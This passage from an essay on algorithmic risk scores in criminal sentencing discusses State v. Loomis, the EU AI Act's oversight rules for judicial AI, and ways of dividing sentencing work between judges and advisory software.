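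In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court had to decide how much a sentencing judge may rely on a risk score. COMPAS had rated the defendant high risk, and he had received a harsh sentence. According to Donohue, he objected that he couldn't challenge the formula's accuracy because it was secret, that it relied on data about groups rather than about him, and that it took account of his sex.

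The court rejected all three objections. It said that the defendant could check and dispute the information fed into COMPAS, that a human made the decision, with the score only as a guide, and that there was no sign that any unconstitutional information had swayed the judge. But it also ruled that judges may not rely solely on COMPAS when deciding whether to imprison someone, and that they must be told about the tool's limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

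The ban on relying "solely" on a score is easy to satisfy. A judge who would have ordered probation without the score can order prison because of it, then also mention the seriousness of the crime. The defendant needs to know whether his sentence would have been different without the score. The trial judge in *Loomis* said it would have been the same. He may have been right, but people are often unaware of what influenced them, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score to check.

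The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. This category excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act's preamble says that a human must still make the final decision. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027.

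*Loomis* and the Act are mainly designed to stop judges from relying on machines too much. Neither would catch a judge who reads the warnings and uses her freedom to disagree with the machine mostly when the defendant is Black.

### Ways to divide the work

How well the compromise works may depend on what the machine tells the judge, and when.

The judge could write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score. This would keep the score from anchoring her first judgement and leave a record of what the advice changed. If she wrote "ten months, suspended" for the 19-year-old and then imposed fourteen months in custody after seeing "high risk", his lawyer would know which change to challenge on appeal. But judges might stick to their first answer and ignore useful advice, as the participants who changed only 7 per cent of their predictions suggest. Showing the score first would probably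 give it more influence, whether or not it was accurate.

A court could go further and have the judge settle how much punishment the offender deserves before she sees any risk score. The score could then affect the choice between prison and supervision but never lengthen the term. This would guard well against philosophy anchoring. Judges who favour instinctive synthesis would object that it splits a single judgement into artificial stages.

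**Advice only on consistency.** Donohue suggests an assistant that tells a judge when she is departing from her own past practice or from her colleagues'. It wouldn't need a theory of what makes a sentence just, and it might catch the extra year that Frankel's judge added after an insult. But it would treat past practice as the standard. If a judge had always given young offenders too little credit for their youth, the assistant would warn her when she began to give them enough. Donohue also worries that a clumsy assistant might be merely annoying, or might amount to improper private communication with the judge, to which neither side could reply.

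The machine could find comparable cases and leave the judge to weigh them. Donohue describes databases, called sentencing information systems, that let judges look up the sentences similar offenders received. A judge sentencing a young man who robbed a shop with a knife and hurt nobody, for example, could look up cases like his. Older versions required judges and their staff to enter a lot of data by hand, and critics thought the entries were unrepresentative. Software that reads transcripts could do much of this data entry.

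This arrangement leaves the weighing to the judge, but finding facts is not morally neutral. The program has to select which cases count as similar, and leaving the 19-year-old's belief about the house out of the summary in effect gives it a weight of zero. The judge would need easy access to the full file, and both sides would need a chance to correct the summary. Using the database would also carry the habits of past judges into new sentences, and if each judge could choose which precedents to follow, sentences might become less equal.

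**Written reasons for overrides.** A judge who had to explain each departure from the machine's advice would find it harder to act on annoyance or prejudice, and an appeal court could look for patterns like Kentucky's. But if only overrides require an explanation, a busy judge will tend to follow the advice. A fairer rule would require her to explain briefly, either way, why the advice did or didn't suit the offender. This would take time, and her stated reasons, like anyone's, might not be the real ones.

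**Random withholding.** The court could make a version of Dane County's odd-and-even rule permanent by randomly hiding the advice in, say, one case in ten. Judges would stay in practice, and the court could regularly compare cases with and without advice to learn whether the score was lengthening sentences for young offenders, which no judge's assurance about a single case can establish. Some defendants would miss advice that would have helped them, but that harm is probably small while there is so little evidence that the advice helps anyone.
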